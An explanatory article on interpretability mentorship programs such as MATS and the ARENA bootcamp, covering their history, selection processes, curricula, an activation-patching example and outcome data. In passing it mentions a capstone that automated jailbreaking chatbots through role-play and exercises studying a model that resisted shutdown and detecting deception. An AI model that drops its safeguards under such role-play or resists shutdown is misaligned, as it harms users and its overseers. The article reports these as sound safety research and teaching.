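# Mentorship programs as a route into interpretability research

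## What are interpretability mentorship programs, and what need did they meet?

An interpretability mentorship program places newcomers with an experienced researcher for a few weeks or months to work on a research project in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its inner workings. From 2022 to 2024, many people entered the field this way instead of through a doctorate. The largest program was the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program, or MATS, in Berkeley, California. MATS serves AI safety research in general, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and interpretability is one of several subjects its participants can choose. MATS called its participants scholars during that period and now calls them fellows. The program still runs, and its autumn 2026 round is scheduled for September 28 to December 4 in Berkeley and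 London.

### What interpretability researchers look for

A language model splits text into small pieces, roughly words. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers and recomputes those numbers in a series of steps, called layers, until it can predict the next piece. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations.

Neel Nanda, who became the busiest interpretability mentor at MATS, used the phrase "social security" as an example in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. A language model has to distinguish "social security" from "social media" because different words are likely to follow. If a certain pattern in the activations appears only when the phrase is "social security", that pattern is a feature, meaning a property of the text that the model represents internally. A circuit is a group of components that compute something together.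 In this example, one component might carry forward the information that the previous word was "social", and another might combine it with the current word, "security".

Models represent far more features than they have neurons, so several features share the same neurons. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are rare. A word is almost never part of "social security" and "blood pressure" at the same time, so one neuron can help represent both and seldom cause confusion. But this makes neurons harder to interpret, because a neuron that responds to both phrases has no single meaning. Researchers therefore train a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of many, hoping that one will represent "social security" alone.

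Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the specific components and computations behind a model's behavior. Nanda compared it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs, in an early 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

### Why newcomers could start quickly

Much of the early work used networks small enough for one person to study closely. One of Nanda's best-known results concerns a one-layer network that adds two numbers and wraps around at 113, as a clock does at 12. Nanda worked out that the network represents the numbers as rotations of a circle and adds them by adding the angles.

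This would matter less if large models worked quite differently from small ones. The best evidence that they sometimes work the same way came from Nanda's time at the AI company Anthropic, where he and his colleagues found a circuit in a two-layer model that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever word followed it then. If a text has already mentioned "Neel Nanda", for example, the circuit predicts "Nanda" after the next "Neel". The team called the key components induction heads, and then found them in every model they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Nanda told The Inside View that he had since seen them in a model with 70 billion. So a beginner without a large company's computers could hope to find something in a small model that also held in large ones. But when Filan asked how far findings from small models carry over, Nanda said he was confused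 about that too, and that induction heads were most of the evidence.

Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free, open-source library for looking at and altering a model's activations. According to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, it has become one of the field's standard tools. He also posted YouTube recordings in which he talks through papers or does research live. The first was a three-hour monologue, and several viewers told him that they understood the paper only after watching it. At the end of 2022 he posted a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty, so that beginners could pick one without already knowing which questions were worth asking. There was no textbook. As late as April 2024, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blog posts and lists.

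There were also very few people to learn from. In the 2023 interview, Nanda put the field at 30 to 50 researchers, up from about five. These are offhand figures, but the order of magnitude is probably right, and Robert Wiblin was speaking of hundreds by 2025. A field of 50 people has few professors and not many jobs, so a student who wanted a doctorate in the subject around 2022 had little choice of supervisor. Even in 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which set out a much longer agenda for the field, was written mostly by people at companies and nonprofits rather than universities.

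The field's small size was also an attraction. On MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, where mentors describe what they supervise, Nanda assured applicants that the field was young enough for a newcomer to reach original work fairly soon, "especially with me to tell you what to prioritise!" Another mentor, Lee Sharkey, wrote there that the field had plenty of low-hanging fruit. Both were recruiting, so they had reason to sound enthusiastic. Nanda was just as insistent that researchers in this field very easily fool themselves. An experiment on a small model can produce a striking plot in an afternoon, but a beginner working alone has no good way to tell whether the plot means anything, even with the free tools.

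### The case for mentors

The organizers of MATS explained their reasoning in the spring of 2022, in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. They believed that working one-to-one with a mentor is the quickest way to learn to do research, and that for many people a reading list alone is worse. Mentors' time was therefore the "limiting constraint", so the organizers let mentors shape the program to their own preferences and leave whenever they liked. They also selected scholars strictly, even if that meant turning away some strong applicants. In return, scholars might save mentors some work by acting as research assistants, and for the first few months the organizers preferred scholars to work on their mentor's agenda rather than their own.

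In the same announcement, the organizers also argued that many people could do this research but were held back because they knew no possible mentors, had no peers to talk to, lacked savings, or could not afford a risky career move. The program therefore offered money and housing. Scholars that summer were to receive $6,000 for the preparatory weeks and $16,000 for the main program, plus living expenses.

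The organizers offered the claim about mentor time as a belief, without data. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61% of that summer's scholars said at least half of the value of MATS had come from their mentor. This is consistent with the claim, but the scholars were comparing their mentor with the program's seminars, coaching and the company of other scholars, not with a summer of reading alone. The retrospective, which MATS staff wrote, repeats that mentor time was the main bottleneck, but also explains that MATS was short of money that summer and had to ration places among its mentors. A few months later, in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* (2023), the organizers asked for donations to pay for more scholars. It seems that at least some mentors would have taken more people than MATS could fund.

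Nanda gives a different explanation of the shortage that the program addressed. He told The Inside View that many talented people wanted to do the work and a number of researchers would mentor them "if someone made them", but it wasn't happening on its own. Mentoring took about two hours a week for each project, which surprised him by being so little. If he is right, mentors' hours were scarce partly because nobody had arranged for researchers to offer them, and an organization that found the applicants, paid them and gave them desks could increase the supply.

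Rocket and colleagues name three qualities that MATS tries to select for and develop.

- Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialty, with enough technical skill to do new research in it.
- Breadth is familiarity with the organizations and research agendas of AI safety, together with a stock of useful results from other fields.
- Taste is judgment about direction: which first step to take, which assumption to question, when to give up on a line of work.

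A determined person can learn much of the first two through reading and practice. Taste is much harder to learn that way, and it is the strongest reason to have a mentor.

### From a theory program to interpretability streams

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group at Stanford University, started MATS in late 2021 to train people in alignment theory rather than interpretability. Alignment theory is the more conceptual side of the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This origin explains the "Theory" in the program's name and its early name, SERI MATS, which it dropped in 2023. Initially, the only mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Participants spent ten hours a week for six weeks reading from Hubinger's list and rewriting an existing piece of research more clearly. Hubinger used this work to decide who would go on to two months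 of research. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, recommended $195,000 in early grants for the program.

The summer 2022 announcement named six mentors, none of whom was there mainly for interpretability, but some scholars worked on it anyway. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins investigated odd strings of text that made GPT models misbehave. MATS also credits that cohort with *A Toy Model of Universality*, a study of small networks by the scholar Bilal Chughtai with Lawrence Chan and Nanda. Nanda was not on that summer's list of mentors. He may have supervised Chughtai informally, or MATS may sort papers by the year the scholar joined.

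The next round, in the autumn of 2022, had places specifically for interpretability. The organizers divided the program into streams, each for one research agenda under its own mentor or mentors. *SERI MATS Program* (2022) lists 17 mentors, including Nanda and Alex Turner. Sharkey joined in time for the same cohort.

Researchers often refer to the cohorts by number. Rocket and colleagues call summer 2023 the fourth, and *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* gives winter 2024-25 as the seventh, which fixes the rest:

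- MATS 1.0: winter 2021-22, the pilot with Hubinger
- MATS 2.0: summer 2022, with the main research phase from July 25 to September 16
- MATS 3.0: winter 2022-23, January 3 to February 24, the first with interpretability streams
- MATS 4.0: summer 2023, July 10 to September 1
- MATS 5.0: winter 2023-24, January to March 15
- MATS 6.0: summer 2024, ten weeks

A ".1" marks the extension phase that follows, in which selected scholars continue their projects. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* records that "MATS 5.1" ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. Cohorts are easy to misidentify because MATS describes summer 2022 as its first full-scale program, though it was the second cohort, and its website lists the winter 2023-24 cohort as "Winter 2024".

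### The mentors

Nanda himself had entered the field through something like an apprenticeship. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, nearly went into finance, and instead spent a year on internships at three research groups, none of which felt quite right. Then Anthropic hired him to work under Chris Olah, who had founded the line of research that Nanda would later teach. After leaving Anthropic he worked independently, and the result on addition, from the first project he had led, convinced him to stay in the field. He joined DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) in early 2023 and later took over its mechanistic interpretability team. He has done much of his mentoring in the evenings, alongside that job.

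Sharkey worked mainly on improving the field's methods, first at the company Conjecture and then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Sparse autoencoders became central to his stream. Turner's scholars looked for a network's goals in its activations and edited those activations to change its behavior.

Five more interpretability mentors joined the winter program MATS 5.0. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, of the nonprofit FAR AI, had worked on finding circuits automatically and wanted to know how networks make plans. Stephen Casper was at MIT. Rumbelow, who had launched the interpretability company Leap Laboratories in early 2023, returned as a mentor a year and a half after being a scholar. Jesse Hoogland, who returned even sooner, had been a scholar in MATS 3.0 and then founded Timaeus, a research organization that studies how structure forms inside a network during training, according to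 MATS. The fifth mentor was the mathematician Daniel Murfet, whose theoretical work underlies that approach.

### The usual route

By 2024 a newcomer could follow a rough sequence. They started with self-study, using Nanda's videos and problem lists or something similar. They might then attend a bootcamp, most often ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches the necessary programming in four to six weeks. Next they did a mentored project, usually with some weeks of remote training before the full-time research phase. An extension of several months then gave them time to finish and publish. The MATS organizers expected scholars to afterward take a job at an AI safety organization, continue academic research or apply for a grant to work independently.

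Many people skipped steps or took them in another order. Nanda required no earlier experience of machine learning or research, though he recommended linear algebra and some coding. Nina Panickssery, a scholar in MATS 4.0 who later became a mentor, wanted applicants who already knew the standard software and had done some interpretability. Of the summer 2023 scholars, 13% already had a doctorate, a step that ordinarily comes near the end. Only 33 of the 60 scholars in that cohort's research phase applied for the extension.

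## What does the ARENA bootcamp teach, and does it prepare people for research?

ARENA teaches people who can already program how to build a language model, train it and study its internal workings. Its founder, Callum McDougall, now works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In their account of the second course, in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall credit two earlier curricula, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) from the AI safety organization Redwood Research and a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Like MLAB, ARENA relies heavily on programming exercises. The organizers thought a lack of hands-on engineering experience kept many people out of AI safety, and that universities were too far behind to help. Participants said their undergraduate courses had not covered transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

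The 2023 course ran for six weeks in the London office of MATS. It had 24 taught days: five on the basics of neural networks, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and four on training on many processors at once. Participants then did a project of their own. Since autumn 2024 the course has lasted five weeks, with an optional first week, and has been held at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by safety researchers from different organizations.

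*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* (2026), by a former participant and teaching assistant, describes a working day that runs from ten to six. The day starts with a lecture, then participants work through exercises in pairs and can ask teaching assistants for help when they get stuck.

### The interpretability week

Participants first write a transformer from scratch, train it and generate text with it. They code both the attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and the MLP layers, which process each word's information separately.

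They then learn to use hooks in TransformerLens, Nanda's library. A hook is a short function that runs when the computation reaches a chosen point in the network. It receives the activations at that point and can save or replace them.

They use this tool to look for induction heads, the components that continue a repeated phrase. A simple way to find them is to give the model the same random string twice in a row. Knowing English doesn't help the model predict the second copy, so a head that attends to the right place in the first copy stands out. They then study a circuit from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The worked example below explains this circuit. Later exercises cover superposition and SAEs.

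Few participants finish all the material. The former teaching assistant counted five or six large exercise sets for the last three days of the week, and had finished two of them as a participant. Some participants in the summer 2026 course told ARENA that they and others got only about halfway through the week's material.

In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall describes creating exercises by replicating a paper's core results, often over one intense weekend, and explaining in writing anything that was confusing. McDougall then splits the code into pieces so that each exercise tests one idea. Participants therefore work through a replication that someone has already completed, which makes the learning fast but leaves out much of what a researcher has to do.

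The final week is meant to make up for this with a capstone, a small research project on a subject participants choose. In 2023 one team studied how a maze-solving network comes to pursue the wrong goal, and another built an automated method for getting chatbots to drop their safeguards by having them play a character. Several people kept working on their capstones long after the course. In 2026 the week also included career talks and advice.

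### A worked example: activation patching

Participants replicate the circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

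A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

This measure cancels out anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as the model's general prediction that a person's name comes next. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.5 means the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

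Activation patching can identify which parts of the model produce this difference. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* has the code, and the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a clean prompt, here the sentence above, and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. The corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is "John".
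2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still as "Mary" minus "John".
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but use a hook to replace the output of one component, such as one attention head, with the output saved from the clean run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Measure how far the answer has moved back toward "Mary".

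The score for step 5 compares three logit differences:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Patching a certain head raises it from −3 to +1.5. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.75, so patching this head restored three quarters of the gap. If patching another head raises the difference only to −2.7, its score is 0.3 / 6, or 0.05. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, 1 means that it restored the clean result, and a negative score means that it pushed the difference below −3.

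Participants repeat this for each of the model's 144 attention heads, or for each layer at each word, and plot the scores. In the TransformerLens demo, which uses eight prompts, the real averages were +3.55 and −3.55. In the early layers, patching had an effect only at the second mention of the repeated name. At about layers 7 and 8, the important information moved to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others move this information to the end of the sentence, and finally the name mover heads copy the name that isn't repeated.

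### What a high score does and does not show

A high score shows that restoring one component's clean output was enough to bring back most of the right answer on these prompts. It is easy to read more into it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn. (They refer beginners to ARENA for an introduction to the technique.)

When patching a component restores the correct answer, earlier components may have done part of the computation, because the output saved from the clean run reflects everything the model computed before that point. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and one neuron, which combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, patching the neuron restores "Prize" completely, because its clean output already includes the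 head's contribution. Patching the head alone has no effect, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace", so the head scores zero even though the model can't do the task without it.

A high score also doesn't show that the model needs the component. To test that, a researcher patches in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. This test can understate a head's importance because other components can compensate for its loss, though its effect usually remains visible. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, backup heads that normally play no part in the task took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another case in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

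The score can also rise because a patch damages the model. Suppose that on the corrupted prompt "John" has a logit of 15 and "Mary" 12, a difference of −3 as before. A damaging patch might lower both to 10. The difference would then be 0 and the score 0.5, but the model would only have lost its preference for "John", without "Mary" becoming more likely in any useful sense. A careful researcher therefore also looks at the two logits separately.

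Finally, the method finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. A name should come next in both, so the method misses the parts of the model that work out that a name is needed.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much these choices matter. They compared swapping a word, as above, with a method other researchers had used, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of that word. The two methods picked out different sets of heads on IOI sentences. Both found only one of the three main name mover heads when the measure was the logit difference. They concluded that finding the whole circuit had required a lot of inspection by hand and a more precise technique, path patching.

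Ordinary patching can affect everything after the patched component. In path patching, only one chosen target receives the new activation, and the rest of the model still receives the old one. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B lies between A and the output. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B merely adjusts the result. These two cases can look the same under ordinary patching, but patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

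Wang and colleagues invented path patching for the IOI study and used it to work backward from the model's output. They started from normal IOI sentences and inserted activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching an important path lowered the logit difference. They first found the name mover heads, then four heads that stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and eventually a circuit of 26 heads.

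### How the interpretability share shrank

In 2023, interpretability and transformers took up eight of the 24 taught days. O'Rourke and McDougall thought this was too much. They saw good reasons for it, since experiments give quick results and need little computing power, but they suspected that the subject was popular with newcomers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much material on it.

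The fourth course, in autumn 2024, added a week on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. ARENA's organizers knew of no good teaching material on safety evaluations, so they wrote their own. Interpretability now took up one of the four taught weeks, and it had the same share in both 2026 courses.

Most of the newest material lies elsewhere. In *New ARENA material* (2026), McDougall announced eight exercise sets, each with one or two days of work. Three belong to the interpretability chapter:

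- Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Participants replicate a study of true and false statements and another on detecting deception.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Participants build the code that feeds the activations in, then use an oracle to compare two versions of a model.
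- Attribution graphs map which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output. Participants compute the links and prune the graph themselves before they use a ready-made library.

The other five sets form a new chapter on alignment science, which studies misbehavior in models and its causes. In one set, participants examine why a model resisted being shut down, and in another they build an AI agent that questions other models to bring out bad behavior. The chapter overlaps with interpretability, because some of its exercises also involve editing activations.

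Participants still like interpretability best. In early 2026, 15 of 29 chose it as their favorite part of the course. That summer, 9 of 26 chose it and only one chose evaluations. But one of the summer participants asked whether ARENA should teach less of it because the industry's priorities were changing.

### Results

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of each course. It chose 33 people from about 350 applicants for its fourth course, and these participants rated their enjoyment at 9.1 out of 10 on average. The table compares this course with the two in 2026. All 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 answered the survey, as did all 26 who finished ARENA 8.0.

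| | 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 7.0 (early 2026) | 8.0 (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 350 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants at the end | 33 | 29 | 26 |
| Enjoyment, out of 10 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Had a confirmed full-time safety job | 4 | none reported | 6 |
| In a hiring process | not reported | 4 | 6 |
| Applying or planning to apply | 24 | 24 | 13 |

The two courses in between were also popular. ARENA 5.0 drew about 330 applicants and scored 9.3 for enjoyment, and ARENA 6.0 drew about 280 and scored 8.7.

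The job figures are weaker evidence than they look. All six people with jobs at the end of the eighth course (ARENA 8.0) had their offers before it began. ARENA reported eight confirmed offers at the end of the fifth course, but most of those people had also arrived with them, hoping the course would help them do the work better. ARENA gave no dates for the four jobs in 2024. The number of hiring processes that began because someone was at ARENA is more useful. There was one in the seventh course and two in the eighth, though a survey on the last day would miss most of the effect on anyone's career.

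The large number of participants who planned to apply for safety jobs doesn't prove much either, because ARENA's two main selection criteria are technical ability and how likely a person is to go into AI safety.

There is better evidence that participants learn something. In summer 2026, their average rating of their own skill in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 out of 10, and their confidence in finding circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to grade capstones on understanding, originality and clarity, which would have tested learning more directly, but the 2026 reports still rely mainly on self-assessments.

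ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. For the whole course, the average answer was 10.2 weeks in 2024 and 9.6 in summer 2026. For the interpretability week alone, it fell from 3.7 weeks to 2.4. Better AI tutors may explain the drop, but a different mix of participants could explain it just as well. One 2026 participant said the course's structure mattered more than speed, because they would never have learned the material without it.

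### Is it worth the money?

O'Rourke and McDougall called the 2023 course "quite expensive to run" but thought that a much tighter budget could preserve most of its value. When ARENA published its 2024 results without saying what the program cost, a reader objected that nobody could compare it with other programs. ARENA had also suggested that the course was a cheap way for someone to discover that AI safety didn't suit them. The reader doubted that this was true of five weeks with all expenses paid, since a weekend hackathon would cost less.

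ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical programs. It selects strictly, pays for travel and housing but not a stipend, and considered its career results strong. It also argued that a hackathon can't replace four weeks of training. These points don't establish a cost per result. Another reader cited a public Open Philanthropy grant of £245,895 for the course. If that was the whole budget, each of the 33 places cost about £7,450, which seems modest for five weeks in London. The cost per additional researcher could be far higher, since some participants would have entered the field anyway.

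### Exercises or research?

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* raises a more basic challenge. Its author, by then a research manager at MATS, wanted ARENA to make its existing exercises an entry requirement and replace them with a week of training in practical tools, then four one-week research projects. ARENA's exercises are small and have one right answer that the supplied tests check, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try and often can't tell whether it worked.

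In the patching exercise, for example, participants receive the prompts, the metric and a model whose circuit Wang and colleagues have already found. In research, choosing these is the difficult part, and Zhang and Nanda found that some of these choices change the result.

Another former participant, who had since completed MATS, agreed, saying that solving the exercises had not done much for their research. They said the lasting benefits were confidence, friendships, contact with the researchers at LISA and the encouragement of having been accepted.

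James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, agreed that four weeks of projects would probably do more for people who already knew the material. But he said most people struggle to get through the material alone, so such a program would have trouble finding applicants. He added that many programs already offer research projects and few teach the skills. Another commenter predicted that participants would spend much of each week relearning the subject and fixing their tools.

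The author also suspected that ARENA serves mainly as a credential. Many participants have already done safety research, and eight of the 26 in summer 2026 came directly from safety work or a fellowship. Four people had gone on to selective fellowships after ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, but the author argued that they would probably have had a good chance anyway, because all these programs look for the same qualities. Hindmarch thought the ARBOx cases could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. He mentioned an unpublished analysis in which attending ARENA seemed to make a difference for applicants near the cutoff, but admitted that the value of the credential could explain that too.

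The critics seem right about what the exercises leave out, and Hindmarch seems right that people need to learn the skills somewhere. ARENA prepares people to run experiments but gives them only about a week of practice in choosing which ones to run.

AI coding tools make this gap more important because they can now write much of the code that participants used to practice writing. McDougall used to advise against AI assistance but now suggests that more people use it to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Some of the 2026 exercises also require more judgment. In one, participants must work out why an experiment failed to change a model's behavior through its activations.

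## How were scholars chosen for an interpretability stream?

MATS chose its mentors first, and each mentor then chose their own scholars. In 2023, applicants applied to a particular mentor and answered questions that the mentor had written. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* advised that one strong application could be worth more than moderate applications to several mentors. The interpretability streams therefore had no common entrance standard. Nanda asked for about ten hours of research, Sharkey for a project proposal, and Rumbelow for an answer to a thought experiment.

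The organizers thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. They also had a financial reason to choose mentors first, because the number of scholars they could pay for depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. When choosing mentors, MATS's leadership considered how much a mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of the agenda, and what the mentor would do otherwise.

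At first there was little competition to be a mentor. In summer 2023, MATS turned down only about two people who had offered, according to a team member in the discussion below Rocket and colleagues' retrospective. For winter 2024-25, MATS asked advisors to rate the mentor candidates, of whom 24 worked on interpretability, 18 on oversight and control, and 14 on evaluations.

### How hard was it to get in?

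In summer 2023, mentors accepted 69 of 461 applicants (15%) for the training phase. Acceptance rates ranged from 0%, for a mentor who found no application good enough, to 31%. The following winter, 63 of 429 applicants (also 15%) reached the research phase, with rates ranging from 2.6% to 33% by mentor.

The summer's 15% figure includes people who left after training, so it isn't directly comparable with the winter's 15%. The 60 scholars in that summer's research phase made up 13% of applicants, so a full place became slightly easier to get in the winter. MATS had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which it estimated paid for about 18 more scholars.

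MATS was highly selective because it expected a few exceptional scholars to account for most of its impact. Even so, Rocket and colleagues concluded that some of the summer 2023 scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified them. Competition has since increased, with about 2,200 people applying for about 120 offers in summer 2026, according to MATS (2026).

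### Nanda's application task

Nanda's applicants spent about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and sent him a write-up of their progress. The limit was 20 hours in summer 2023 and 16 the next winter. According to the instructions, he didn't expect them to solve the problem, to know the field, to get impressive results "or really to feel that you know what you're doing."

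On MATS's interpretability page, Nanda explained how he judged the results. He wanted people who ran experiments instead of mostly reading, doubted their own findings and could explain them clearly. An applicant could be adequate at everything or outstanding at one thing. He valued a small, rigorous claim much more than a bold one with weak support. Suppose an applicant studied how a small model closes brackets in code. They would do better to report that one attention head mattered on 50 prompts, and to include an alternative explanation they couldn't rule out, than to claim they had found the model's "bracket circuit".

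He gave enthusiasm little weight because it is easy to fake, and tried to allow for how much each applicant already knew. He also admitted to preferring people excited by the same research questions as he was, though he advised applicants not to tailor their work to this preference.

Nanda's stream had no interview, as he pointed out in a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024). He added that his stream weighed "quite different things" from the others.

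### The training phase and the sprint

Applicants who did well entered a remote training phase, which ran from November 20 to December 22 for the winter 2023-24 cohort. In the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live, brainstormed open problems with him and attended lectures on the main techniques, including SAEs. They read papers in groups, including the study of indirect objects that ARENA's participants replicate, and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. They also worked together on research challenges, often programming in pairs.

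In the last two weeks, the research sprint, each pair carried out a small project. Nanda based his decisions mainly on this work. Successful pairs continued the same project in Berkeley as their main research.

Thirty people entered that training phase as candidates, and ten continued. Another 14 took part as auditors, knowing that they could not continue. They were allowed to do the sprint, but MATS knew of none who did. Twenty-four participants received a $4,800 stipend, and 15 others took part without one because money was short. These figures add up to 39 people, not 44, so it isn't clear whether every candidate received the stipend.

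Nanda has kept the same basic process since then. The table compares two early rounds with the one he advertised in August 2025.

| Research phase | Application task | In the training phase | Went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | about 10 hours, at most 20 | 22 finished | 9 |
| Winter 2023-24 | about 10 hours, at most 16 | 30 entered | 10 |
| January to March 2026 | about 12 hours, at most 20 | about 32 planned | about 8 planned |

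The next round, for summer 2026, also had about 32 training places and about 8 research places, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025). A trainee's chance of moving on to research has therefore fallen from about 40% in summer 2023 to about 25%.

By 2025 Nanda called the training phase the exploration phase and described it as unstructured. Candidates prepared part-time for three weeks however they liked, then worked full-time on the sprint for two weeks. He allowed up to two extra hours to write a summary of the application task.

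The biggest change was in the use of AI. Nanda now strongly recommends that applicants use language models for the task, including its code and writing, because he wants to know how well they do research with the tools they would really use. He still rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. MATS was stricter in a separate test of research taste, which about 394 applicants took for summer 2026. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) lists "Cheated" as a possible result, for people who misused AI tools. Nanda's rule is easier to apply to 12 hours of unsupervised work. But working code now reveals less about an applicant, so the task is more a measure of how they choose a question and experiments.

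### What other mentors asked for

Rumbelow's question for winter 2023-24 required no experiments. Applicants had to imagine a trained model that they could run on any number of inputs, but without access to its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. They had to explain what they could find out about what the model had learned from its training data, and how having the gradients would change this. A good answer might explain that a researcher without gradients has to search by trial and error, but can use gradients to adjust an input step by step until it produces a chosen output as strongly as possible. Someone could write this in an evening. The question tests reasoning but gives little evidence of whether an applicant can get an experiment to work.

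Sharkey's process was closer to an academic application. Besides the proposal, MATS's page lists scientific background, mathematics, engineering, knowledge of AI safety and conscientiousness as selection criteria. Conscientiousness is included because an interpretability project has no natural end and someone has to bring it to a usable state. Sharkey thought applicants neither gained nor lost by inventing their own project instead of taking one from a list. Inventing one showed independence, but Sharkey found most people's ideas less interesting than the ones on the list.

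Some mentors also used a coding test. For winter 2023-24, MATS hired the testing company CodeSignal to check general programming ability, but could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Among accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Some applicants with perfect scores were still rejected.

Later cohorts provided a better check on these tests. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) compared scores with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings in three cohorts from winter 2024-25 to winter 2025-26. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% by chance. But among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of their work (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

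This evidence against coding tests is weaker than it seems because mentors could rate only the scholars who were admitted. Those admitted with low scores probably had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding skill. Each cohort also had only 57 to 71 scholars with both a score and a rating. Still, the test is hard to defend because it influenced admission but did not predict mentors' ratings in three cohorts. MATS recommended dropping it or giving it less weight.

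### Does a work sample find different people?

The case for Nanda's method is that it looks directly at research, so an applicant doesn't need a degree or a publication to show ability. Of his eight scholars in summer 2025, five had little earlier experience of mechanistic interpretability. He listed the backgrounds of 33 scholars from his four most recent cohorts up to then:

- 9 doctoral students or recent doctoral graduates in machine learning
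- 7 undergraduates
- 5 former software engineers
- 3 master's students in machine learning
- 3 independent researchers
- 2 quantitative traders
- 4 others: a physics doctoral student, two postdoctoral researchers and a former entrepreneur

The selection of undergraduates and engineers supports Nanda's claim that he doesn't select on credentials. But at least 12 of the 33, or 36%, were doctoral students or had finished a doctorate. In MATS as a whole, the figure was 23% in summer 2023 and 28% the next winter. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but Nanda's scholars don't seem to have had fewer academic credentials than MATS scholars overall. Research training probably helps people do well on a research task.

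More direct evidence comes from summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally and Nanda kept his own process. A language model scored the written applications, and the best went on to the mentors. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) identified 23 of Nanda's trainees who had also entered this general pool. Nine passed the screen and 14 failed, yet eight of the 14 (57%) ended up on a mentor's list of people to accept or keep in reserve. That rate was about the same as for the nine who passed, and far above the 19% for all applicants in empirical research who reached the mentors.

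The mentor who listed them may have been Nanda. If so, the result shows only that his assessment differed from the screening result, not which was right. The 57% is also very uncertain because it is based on only 14 people. MATS left Nanda's stream out of its comparisons between mentors, so its analysis can't show whether a good sprint predicts good research later.

Information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts, which is a reason to watch people work before admitting them. A two-week research sprint should reveal things that an application leaves out. However, Nanda judges projects done in pairs, so a candidate's chances depend partly on their partner.

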